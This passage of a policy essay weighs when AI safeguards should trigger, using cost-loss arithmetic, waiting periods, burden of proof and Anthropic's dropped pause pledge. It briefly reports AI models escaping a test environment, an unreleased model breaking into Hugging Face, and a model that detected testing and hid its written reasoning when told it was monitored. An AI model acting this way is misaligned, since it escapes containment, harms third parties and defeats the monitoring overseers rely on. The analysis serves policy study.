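The restriction on public access therefore looks timely. It began before release, and the partners used the following months to fix flaws. Anthropic was late to contain Mythos, which had already escaped from its test environment. The decision to withhold the model also seems to have rested on the company's judgement, because none of the capability thresholds in the policy Anthropic published that July covers hacking. A company less worried about the model could have released it under a similar policy.

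Claude Fable 5 was out of service for about 18 days in June 2026, the same month the US government issued an order against Anthropic's released models. The government can issue such an order whether or not a model has crossed a company's own threshold, so the order is poor evidence about whether those thresholds are set at the right level.

### The Hugging Face break-in and Astra

OpenAI's ratings of its models' hacking ability rose quickly. In July 2025, it rated ChatGPT agent below High for cybersecurity. None of the OpenAI models tested could complete an attack on a simulated network of a small online shop, even with hints. By February 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, High for cybersecurity.

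The unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was not Astra. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High at the time, and it did not tell the public that any model might be Critical until 7 August, when it warned about Astra.

The break-in is the clearest case of a late trigger so far. OpenAI may have rated the model too low, as Wildeford's criticism implied, or the rating may have been right but the rule attached to it too weak. A High rating requires safeguards only before release, so an unreleased model could be correctly rated High and still cause damage before any safeguards were required. If the second explanation is right, better tests wouldn't have helped, and OpenAI would have needed to contain High models from the first day it ran them.

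The safety review that OpenAI now describes before staff begin using a model fits the second explanation at least in part.

With Astra, OpenAI acted sooner, adding monitoring before it had confirmed the danger. Luisa Rodriguez says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, which she calls admirable and expensive. The safeguards were on before the public could use the model, so the hacking trigger was timely in that sense. Whether it would have fired so promptly without the embarrassment of July is less clear.

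Rodriguez is much more critical of what came next. The outside testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told the model that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The trigger had measured what the model could do, but the testers' doubts were about how it would behave. OpenAI got a timely warning about Astra's hacking skills but still had no reliable way to judge whether the model would misuse them.

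She concludes more broadly that checkpoints based on dangerous capabilities tend to come too late. A model that reaches one already exists, so somebody could steal it or it could try to escape. The Mythos escape and the Hugging Face break-in both support her conclusion. But an earlier checkpoint would have to rely on weaker evidence, and the biology cases show how hard it already is to tell a real danger from a false alarm.

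### Judging an alarm afterwards

Late triggers are easier to detect than false alarms, so a count of known errors can't show that triggers usually fire too late. A break-in can reveal that a trigger fired late, but false alarms are almost never discovered, because a working safeguard prevents the harm that would show whether it was needed. Some misses are also hidden, since a dangerous model that nobody has yet misused looks just like a harmless one.

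The lack of attacks so far is also weak evidence, because successful biological attacks are extremely rare anyway. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* pointed out in February 2026 that nobody had yet carried out a real biological attack with AI's help, and that experts still disagreed about how worried to be. If an unprotected model doubled the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1% to 2%, a year without one would be 98% likely with the model and 99% likely without it, a likelihood ratio of 0.99. Ten years without an attack would lower the ratio only to about 0.9.

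Researchers can get better evidence by studying the model with its safeguards off, as Hong and colleagues did. Companies can also look at what their filters stop. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that scientists and state-backed groups were using Claude for potentially dangerous biology. This shows that there were people for the filters to stop, but not that the model's answers would have helped them.

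If open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to six months in biology, as they do in general ability, then people have been able to run something like Opus 4 without filters since late 2025. There has been no known attack, which is mildly reassuring about models of that ability. But the lag in biology may be longer, and a weapon could take years to prepare.

The verdicts below are about whether each safeguard came at the right time for the model, not whether the developer decided sensibly given what it knew.

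| Case | Date | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Undecidable, perhaps early | The laboratory trial found no significant help for novices, but it could easily have missed a doubling |
| High biological rating for ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Undecidable | The trial's list of models doesn't include it, and it was only slightly better than o3, which had no such rating |
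| High cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Undecidable | The July break-in shows that the concern was reasonable, but a different model was responsible |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Timely for the public, late for containment | Independent tests confirmed a large jump in hacking ability, but the model had already escaped its test environment |
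| OpenAI's safeguards before the Hugging Face break-in | July 2026 | Late | An unreleased model harmed another company before the rules required enough protection |
| Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra | August to September 2026 | Timely for hacking | Monitoring began before release, although testers couldn't tell whether the model would behave safely |

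## Can graduated safeguards make both errors cheaper?

Anthropic could put filters on Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model was dangerous because the filters were a fairly small burden. If its only safeguard had been a halt, it would have had to choose between stopping a model that was probably harmless and releasing it with no protection. Graduated safeguards let a developer take a less disruptive precaution while the evidence is unclear.

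### Three steps, three trigger points

Suppose a developer can run extra tests for $1 million, add filters and restrict access for $50 million, or halt the project for $2 billion. If the model is dangerous, each step would avoid a loss of $8 billion, the pessimist's figure from the earlier example. By the cost-loss rule, a step is worth taking once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds the step's cost divided by $8 billion.

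| Step | Cost | Worthwhile above | False alarms for each real one at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | $1 million | About 0.01% | 7,999 |
| Filters and restricted access | $50 million | About 0.6% | 159 |
| Halt | $2 billion | 25% | 3 |

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the developer's only safeguard is to halt, it would have to spend $2 billion to avoid an average loss of $800 million, so it does nothing. With filters, it can avoid the same loss for $50 million. If the model turns out to be harmless, the false alarm has wasted $50 million instead of $2 billion.

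Lowering the halt's trigger point to 0.6% would be a terrible substitute. The developer would halt about 160 models, at a cost of $320 billion, for each $8 billion disaster it avoided.

The example assumes that filters stop as much harm as a halt, which they rarely do. If they would stop $6 billion of the $8 billion in harm, they are still worth using when the probability of danger is above about 0.8%. A halt would then prevent only $2 billion more harm and cost $1.95 billion more, so it would make sense only if danger were almost certain. If the filters would stop just $1 billion, they are worth using above 5% and a halt above about 28%. A halt is therefore most useful against dangers that filters barely reduce, such as stolen weights or an unreleased model that breaks out of its test environment.

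Tests prevent harm only if somebody acts on the results. If the developer acted on the weaker test from the earlier example, it would also put filters on a fifth of its harmless models. With the cost of those unneeded filters included, the test is worth $1 million only if the chance of danger is above about 0.15%.

A safeguard can also be tightened or loosened by degrees. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the government make companies spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on published safety research. That would leave 5% for making models more capable, and the government could change the shares as it measured how fast models were improving. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof prefers adjustable caps or taxes to a complete pause because nobody can predict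 which months will matter most.

### Who has to prove what

A rule can leave safeguards off until somebody shows that a model is dangerous, or keep them on until the developer rules out danger. The trigger points in the example suggest that the default should differ for each step. Filters are worthwhile once the chance of danger reaches 0.6%, so the developer should have to show that a model is safe enough to do without them. A halt is worthwhile only once that chance reaches 25%, so anyone who wants to stop a $2 billion project should have to offer some evidence of danger, though much less than proof.

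Anthropic used to place more of this burden on itself. Under its old policy, once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher, the company had to provide an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that the company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" at a higher threshold for automated research.

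When tests are inconclusive, the burden of proof determines what happens. OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers couldn't tell whether it was safe. If OpenAI had needed to rule out danger first, it would have had to hold Astra back.

Some people who want AI to slow down still oppose using developers' safety arguments as the main way to slow it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and might approve dangerous models. They might also favour some companies over others, or hold models back for so long that an adversary gets ahead.

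Westover also thinks that a check before each release may come too late, because a thief could steal a company's research methods before the company had built anything dangerous. He would start with blunter limits, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research.

His criticism is strong where the choice is between release and a halt, because either mistake would have very serious consequences. It is weaker for filters, because a developer that can't make a convincing case only has to keep a $50 million safeguard running, so the auditor is under less pressure to accept a bad argument.

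Whoever has the burden of proof, "ruling out" danger has to mean showing that the risk is below some limit. AI Futures Project offers an illustrative limit of a 1% chance per company per month of an irreversible AI takeover, and acknowledges that this is enormously high by the standards of aviation. The figure is so high because the project assumes that the United States acts alone and has to stay ahead of China. A stricter limit might require a longer slowdown than one country could make without losing its lead.

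### How a false alarm ends

An unneeded safeguard costs more the longer it stays on. If the $50 million filters cost that much every year and nobody reviews them, a false alarm wastes $250 million in five years. If a study finds after six months that the model doesn't need the filters and the developer removes them, the waste is $25 million plus the cost of the study.

The developer should say beforehand what test result would justify removing the safeguard, which Anthropic didn't do when it announced the protections for Opus 4. In the example, the developer should remove the filters once the chance of danger falls below about 0.6%. A model that starts at 2% would fall to about 0.25% after one clean result on the weaker test, which is low enough. A model that starts at 10% would still be at 1.4%, so the developer would need a better test.

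An expiry date helps when nobody has a strong reason to arrange that study. But the safeguard could lapse while the model is still dangerous, because the responsible people are busy or a company lobbies against renewal. Automatic expiry therefore suits a halt better than a filter, since wrongly continuing a halt does far more harm. For filters, a compulsory review would be safer.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has postponed its next large training run from November to January and will extend the delay if its safety and security progress falls short. Customers and investors therefore know when the next decision is due, but Anthropic itself will decide whether its progress is good enough.

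The rules may also need review. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early if-then commitments to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that a company releases to find its faults. He suggests that critics judge a company less by how rigorous its commitments are and more by how often it revises them and whether it settles the open questions it has listed. This is sensible for a young field, but frequent revision also gives a company more chances to weaken an inconvenient rule.

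### Letting some people in first

Staged release and access for vetted users make a false alarm cheaper because some people can still use the model. Suppose $40 million of the filters' $50 million cost comes from refusing legitimate biologists and security researchers. If vetting restores access for three-quarters of them, the filters cost $20 million, and their trigger point falls from about 0.6% to 0.25%. If a few attackers also get through and the filters prevent a tenth less harm, the trigger point rises only to about 0.28%.

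Who gets access first matters most when those people can use it to reduce the danger for everyone else. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cite hacking as an example. Anthropic's partners used Mythos to repair software before attackers had anything similar, and a US government programme now provides 30 days of early access for the same purpose. Fist and Khan think this would be much harder for biological weapons, because defenders may be unable to develop and distribute protection in time. Early access for virologists would still help legitimate research, but it would not make a later general release much safer.

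Staged release usually starts inside the company, which has its own risks. Fist and Khan note that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before selling them. If AI research speeds up, this delay could leave a company with far more capable AI than anyone else.

### Why a company might not declare a threshold

Anthropic's old policy would have required very expensive safeguards, or even a pause, if a model crossed a higher threshold. The company therefore had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one, which could mislead the public about the risk. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as a justification for rewriting the policy.

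The temptation grows with the cost, as the example shows. If, as before, the developer would bear only 1% of the harm, avoiding the $8 billion loss is worth $80 million to it.

| Step | Society should act above | The company gains by acting above |
|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | About 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Filters and restricted access | About 0.6% | 62.5% |
| Halt | 25% | Never |

The company would lose money by declaring that the model had crossed a threshold that requires a halt, even if it were certain that the model was dangerous. It would be much more willing to declare that the model had crossed one that requires only testing. Splitting a heavy consequence into steps therefore produces more honest reports at the lower levels, but the company still has a motive not to report that the model has crossed the halt threshold.

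Anthropic's own solution was largely to remove the heavy consequence by dropping its implied promise to pause. It instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it can conclude that the risk across the industry is unacceptable even if it decides to proceed. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, mainly because the Risk Reports and a new public roadmap of safety goals make the company more open. They had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause even under the old policy. They still think that announcing an unacceptable risk and carrying on will alarm other people less than a pause would have.

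A dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is AI progress at twice the pace of 2018 to 2024, shows how much room a company can have to dispute whether it has crossed a threshold. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that a METR investigation published in November 2026 found Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. But a company that wanted to deny this could point to the lower end of the range. Anthropic now has less reason to do so, because crossing the threshold mainly commits it to pursuing goals on its safety roadmap, which it describes as "no hard commitments".

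### Outside evaluators

One remedy is to have an outside evaluator decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. An evaluator that loses no money from a halt has no financial reason to avoid declaring one. METR's investigation was a step in this direction. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reached a conclusion uncomfortable for the company.

According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic still redacted the most important evidence, saying competitors could use it to speed up their own research. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the estimate rests on strong data. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building, so critics doubt that it can act as a check on the company.

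Under the new policy, Anthropic has to submit a Risk Report for independent review only if the model is "highly capable" and the company judges that it has redacted the report significantly. Williams and Freund call "highly capable" a very high bar and compare the arrangement to a company grading its own homework. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations exist to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund answer that committing to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them.

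A law could give evaluators access that companies can't withdraw. Amodei now wants Congress to require every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but observes that companies have so far withheld full access to protect their trade secrets. He also asks what would make a company act on an audit's findings. If an evaluator can declare that a threshold has been crossed but can't force a response, the company can no longer claim ignorance, though it still has an incentive to continue.

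### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts one use of a new model for a fixed time. In November 2026, Amodei proposed one to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors, which help build the next ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal, which would stop companies for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", so the waiting period is a middle step between pausing and continuing at full speed.

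Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at developing upcoming models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It can still use older models for that research, which limits both the disruption from the wait and its benefit.

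This kind of safeguard causes little delay when the alarm is false. If a new model would make AI research only 10% faster, a 60-day wait loses about five and a half days' worth of work at the new pace. If it would make research three times as fast, the wait loses 40 days' worth. A developer doesn't need to know the speedup beforehand, because the amount of work lost automatically grows with it.

Two analyses estimate how much time the waits would gain in total.

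| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months, for 60–90 days | 126 days |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. The total delay can still exceed 60 days, presumably because each generation of models arrives later and then has its own waiting period. The delay is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might gain.

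The two analyses aren't independent evidence, because both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland also assumes, generously by his own account, that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. His figures are medians from wide ranges of outcomes. The underlying forecasts can also change quickly. Before METR's November report, the most bullish of the project's forecasters gave even odds that AI would be able to do all AI research before 2029. Afterwards, according to Lifland and colleagues, all of them thought 2027 likely.

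The proportions are probably more reliable than the totals. In both analyses, a wait about four times as long produces a delay roughly three to five times as long. Someone who wants six more months of preparation should therefore ask for a wait much longer than 14 days. AI Futures Project suggests using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then also often get a model before the company used it for research.

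Lifland estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks, as Anthropic did, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. But according to The Straits Times, Anthropic also used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its systems. This work could make the postponement worthwhile even if it hardly slows the technology.

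### Steps that are worth taking anyway

Some preparation costs so little, or has so many other uses, that it hardly needs a trigger. In the cost-loss rule, a step whose other benefits cover its cost has a C of zero or less, so it is worthwhile at any probability of danger. Repairing flaws in widely used software is one example, since ordinary criminals exploit them too.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, build a whole programme around this idea. They aren't sure that slowing AI research would do more good than harm. They think governments should nevertheless prepare, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand something crude, such as a ban on new data centres. They set five conditions for any step:

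- It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks never arrive.
- It doesn't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulator that somebody could easily misuse.

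Their recommendations include more expertise in government, better defences against disruption, and technology that lets rivals verify an agreement without trusting each other. They also want Congress to require more openness about models that companies use internally. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those from internal use. A report does little harm if the incident proves minor, and it could warn a government early about another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

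They are more cautious about trade secrets. They think companies should share technical information about how AI is progressing, but that the law should compel public disclosure only of information about managing risk. They would set thresholds in advance for slowing AI research. If evidence later justifies a slowdown, they would move staff and computing power from the riskiest work to safety research and to applying existing AI.

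Whether a policy counts as "low-regret" still depends on what a person fears. One of the programme's aims is to extend the American lead over China, which would give more time to manage the risks. A reader of Fist and Khan's first article objected that this could mean continuing research they might later want to slow. An extra reporting duty is much easier to defend as low-regret than a faster race.

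### Ratchets, substitutes and loopholes

Optimists may fear, with some reason, that each small step makes the next one easier. AI Futures Project lists setting a precedent as an advantage of starting early, and Anthropic says it may lengthen its 14-day wait. An optimist who accepts a two-week wait could reasonably worry about later being asked to accept nine months.

Companies' own policies have also moved in the opposite direction. In 2026, Anthropic kept its existing filters and security but gave up its implied promise to pause, and it now only recommends the security needed to stop state-backed thieves. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. So the less burdensome steps have lasted while some of the more burdensome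 ones have weakened. A law might be harder to loosen than a voluntary policy, because repealing it takes longer.

This record supports the pessimists' complaint that cheap steps can replace strong ones. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being dangerous and only a halt would prevent the $8 billion loss. The expected loss without a halt is $3.2 billion, and an accurate report of the danger does not reduce that loss unless it leads to a halt. Developers and regulators can reduce this problem by stating in advance which evidence would require the stronger step and preparing that step while the cheaper one is in effect.

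More steps also mean more definitions to argue about. A company could split one improvement across several models so that none "significantly" advances the frontier, or describe capability research as safety testing if testing is exempt from a waiting period. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. It also warns that a badly run system of risk assessments could displace simpler rules that are harder to game. An auditor can check a model's training date far more easily than a 200-page argument that the model is safe. Three steps with plain conditions may therefore protect people better than ten, even though ten would fit the cost-loss rule more closely.

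## Can one trigger point satisfy both optimists and pessimists?

Optimists and pessimists can accept the same trigger even if they disagree about AI. Each camp only has to prefer the trigger to what would happen without a deal, which economists call the fallback. The trigger points that both camps prefer to the fallback make up the bargaining range.

### Agreeing on a test that neither camp trusts

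In the earlier example, the optimist wants safeguards when the chance of danger is above 10%, and the pessimist wants them when it is above 0.625%. The table shows how much each expects to gain per model, compared with having no safeguards, at four possible cut-offs on one imperfect test. The figures are illustrative.

| Cut-off | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Pessimist's gain | Optimist's gain |
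|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 30% | 1% | $238 million | $0.2 million |
| High | 60% | 4% | $475 million | −$0.6 million |
| Middle | 90% | 20% | $707 million | −$7.9 million |
| Low | 99% | 50% | $765 million | −$22.6 million |
| None: safeguards on every model | 100% | 100% | $750 million | −$47.5 million |

Suppose that without a deal, legislators are equally likely to require safeguards on every model or on none. That gamble is worth $375 million to the pessimist and −$23.8 million to the optimist. The optimist prefers all four cut-offs to this gamble, and the pessimist prefers all but the very high one, so the other three are in the bargaining range.

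The middle cut-off is the weaker test from the earlier example, whose results changed neither camp's mind. Both camps would still agree to it, because it catches more dangerous models and burdens fewer harmless ones than an even chance of the strict law passing would. More generally, if both camps think the strict law has a probability w of passing, they both gain from any cut-off that flags a share greater than w of the dangerous models and a share less than w of the harmless ones.

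The fallback also affects which camp gets the better deal. If both camps put the strict law's chances at 10%, only the two highest cut-offs are in the range, whereas at 90% only the two lowest are.

The range disappears when each camp expects to win. If the pessimist thinks the strict law is 90% likely and the optimist thinks it is 10% likely, the pessimist will accept only the two lowest cut-offs and the optimist only the two highest. Several things could bring them back together:

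- A better test. The stronger test from the earlier example is worth $753 million to the pessimist and about $0.1 million to the optimist. The pessimist prefers it to safeguards on every model and the optimist prefers it to none, so both would sign whatever they expected from legislators.
- Cheaper safeguards. At $5 million instead of $50 million, both camps would accept the middle and low cut-offs, even with their conflicting forecasts.
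- A worse fallback. If a long political fight would cost the optimist more than about $3.2 million per model, the optimist would accept the middle cut-off too.
- A trade. Moving from the high cut-off to the middle one gains the pessimist $231 million and costs the optimist about $7 million. The pessimist could offer something in return, such as an exemption for small companies.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives another reason to think that people with different estimates of the risk could share a rule. In this economic model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe, within limits on how much service customers lose and how long each new capability is delayed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially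 early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if AI is very dangerous, and from 25% to 14% if it is less dangerous. In both cases, the reduced chance is within one percentage point of that achieved by the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

However, both starting figures are pessimistic. An optimist who puts the risk at 0.5% would object to how much service customers lose, which is an assumption in the model.

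### Cheap to sign, expensive to keep

Karnofsky argues that optimists and pessimists can accept the same if-then commitment. This argument works well when they sign the commitment, since an optimist who sees a 2% chance that it will ever require a $2 billion halt expects to pay $40 million. But if the trigger fires, the optimist has to pay the full $2 billion.

The optimist may also think the alarm is false. By their estimate, a model flagged at the middle cut-off has only a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, so safeguards costing $50 million would prevent about $11 million of harm on average. Keeping the promise would lose them about $39 million, so they will want to break it unless breaking it would lose them more through lawsuits or damaged trust.

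After a model passes the test, the pessimist still sees a 1.4% chance of danger. At that probability, the safeguards would be worth about $60 million more than they cost, so the pessimist will be just as tempted to lower the cut-off as the optimist is to dispute the test when a model fails it.

Painter's version of the argument, that sceptics lose nothing if they are right, also assumes that the test raises no false alarms. The middle cut-off flags a fifth of harmless models, so even someone certain that no model will ever be dangerous should expect to pay an average of $10 million per model.

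The compromise is most likely to hold the first time the test triggers the safeguards if they impose little burden or the test is good enough to persuade the optimist. Otherwise, someone has to be able to enforce the compromise.

### Has the line already moved?

Some pessimists argue that developers have already ignored important warning signs. They propose "retroactive if-then commitments", in which people imagine what a cautious person would have promised in 2020. That person might have promised to pause development if an AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done that, or come close, and development has continued. These pessimists think companies should act as though they had made that promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They think this should hold even if a model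 falls just short of the imagined line, because a cautious rule should apply to anything that looks potentially dangerous.

The argument is a useful check on people's tendency to gradually accept what would once have alarmed them. But nobody made these promises, and it is easy to pick out, in hindsight, the fears from 2020 that came true. Somebody writing in 2019 might have promised to pause once a model could write convincing paragraphs, which GPT-2 could already do. Few people would want to honour that promise today. People who set a trigger point early know less than those who later apply it, so moving it can be an honest correction.

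Optimists complain that the predicted danger is always just ahead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period because of something AI can't do yet but may soon. In biology, optimists can point to the laboratory trial that found that models like Claude Opus 4 gave novices no clear benefit. Anthropic had already put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4, and it then applied the same safeguards to later models.

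This complaint has the same weakness, because an optimist can cite the warnings that came to nothing and leave out the Hugging Face break-in. Both camps would have a stronger case if they wrote down now which results would change their minds and let someone else keep the list.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic gave up its implied promise to pause in February 2026, before any model had reached the levels where keeping the promise would have been most burdensome. Besides controlling its own models, the company had hoped its original 2023 policy would push its staff to build safeguards, encourage rivals to adopt similar rules, and give governments a reason to act whenever a model crossed a threshold. It knew one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at the highest levels, and hoped governments would be helping by then.

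The first two hopes largely came true. Anthropic built better misuse filters to meet its own standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Governments moved much more slowly.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", so it couldn't make a strong case to others that the danger was real. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. And the policy's highest levels called for protections that a single company would find very hard to build. Anthropic cited RAND's top security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers and which RAND describes as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining its highest safeguards loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

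Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He now thinks the design he had helped create wrongly assumed that a model would cross a single line, early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough for a warning to persuade governments. Instead, he expects a long period in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor convince other people that it is high. If Anthropic paused alone during that period, he thinks, it would look alarmist, and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and hire staff.

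Karnofsky also regrets how he and METR chose the required safeguards. They asked what would make the risk low, and assumed that companies would object to anything unachievable. Strong filters for weapons advice turned out to be difficult but possible, and a public goal helped many teams at Anthropic work together on them. But Anthropic's leaders also saw a reasonable chance of needing protection against state-backed thieves within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build it that quickly without pausing development, perhaps for years. He compares setting safeguard goals to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

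The pledge also put pressure on the people assessing the models. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the higher thresholds.

He says a large voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies. He wanted them to speed up work on safeguards, test practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. Yet his 2024 primer said that a developer that couldn't meet the conditions should delay or stop. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

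Some critics weren't surprised that Anthropic weakened its promises. One was more disappointed that Karnofsky, like Amodei, seemed to be shirking responsibility for the lack of government regulation. Others object to the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic says it stays at the frontier partly to start a "race to the top", where rivals copy its safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that this also speeds up the race to superintelligence, which is not worth it if even the best company's practices are "woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place.

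Karnofsky's best answer is that a company under pressure would have scrapped an impossible rule anyway, perhaps along with the rest of its safety policy. He prefers safeguards that a company will actually build. His argument is persuasive for modest risks, but it does little to reassure pessimists who fear a danger that only a pause could prevent.

The new policy makes it somewhat embarrassing for Anthropic to continue. If the company goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain in a Risk Report how the model's abilities and safeguards compare with competitors', and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. In an essay quoted by Lifland, Amodei also said that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is still an if-then commitment, but it has no test for when it applies.

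### Ambiguous tests or competition?

Anthropic blamed both ambiguous tests and competition, and these two problems have different remedies. Its precautionary safeguards on Claude Opus 4 suggest that a trigger can work despite ambiguous tests if the company can bear the consequences of acting on it.

Clear tests wouldn't have been enough to save the pledge to pause, either. Karnofsky thinks responsible companies generally shouldn't slow down alone while others carry on, although he can imagine a future where a lone pause would be worthwhile as a warning. So competition seems to be the more direct reason Anthropic dropped the pledge. Ambiguity contributed by making it harder to persuade governments and rivals to join in, and their joining would have reduced the competition.

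A promise to stop if everyone else stops works in a "prisoner's dilemma", where every company would prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing. Karnofsky doesn't think AI companies are in that situation, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as a chance to catch up. In June 2026, Tech Trenches made a similar criticism of an Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

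Even companies that want to slow down together could get into legal trouble. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American courts could treat such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law that protects joint research would cover them only partly, so they would probably need the government's involvement or a new exemption.

An American law still wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but this may matter less than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and research. If American companies held back each release for six more months, Chinese companies would wait longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or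 research methods would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. If that is right, racing is a less attractive fallback than its supporters think, and they should be willing to accept a stricter trigger. The estimates are uncertain, though, and Chinese companies could try to replace what they now learn from American ones.

### California's attempt to bind every developer

California's legislature tried to solve the competition problem in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have bound every large developer doing business in the state. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass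 casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he argued that a rule based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

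Newsom's first objection is partly an argument for capability triggers, since a test can catch a small but dangerous model that a size limit would miss. But the state laws that followed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't name any capability that automatically requires a particular safeguard. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the limit of 10²⁶ calculations to decide which models it covers. It requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a safety framework.

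Optimists had little reason to accept more than this, because the default after the veto was no state law. Pessimists at least got public documents they can compare with what the companies do. But a company can still rewrite a threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it does so openly.

### What the two camps have agreed on

The most promising attempt at a shared position came in 2025, from five people with very different expectations. Three had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and rapidly becomes superhuman, and the other two were Narayanan and Kapoor. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together after a two-day workshop where people from both sides had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

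Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points of agreement. Among other things, the group thinks that:

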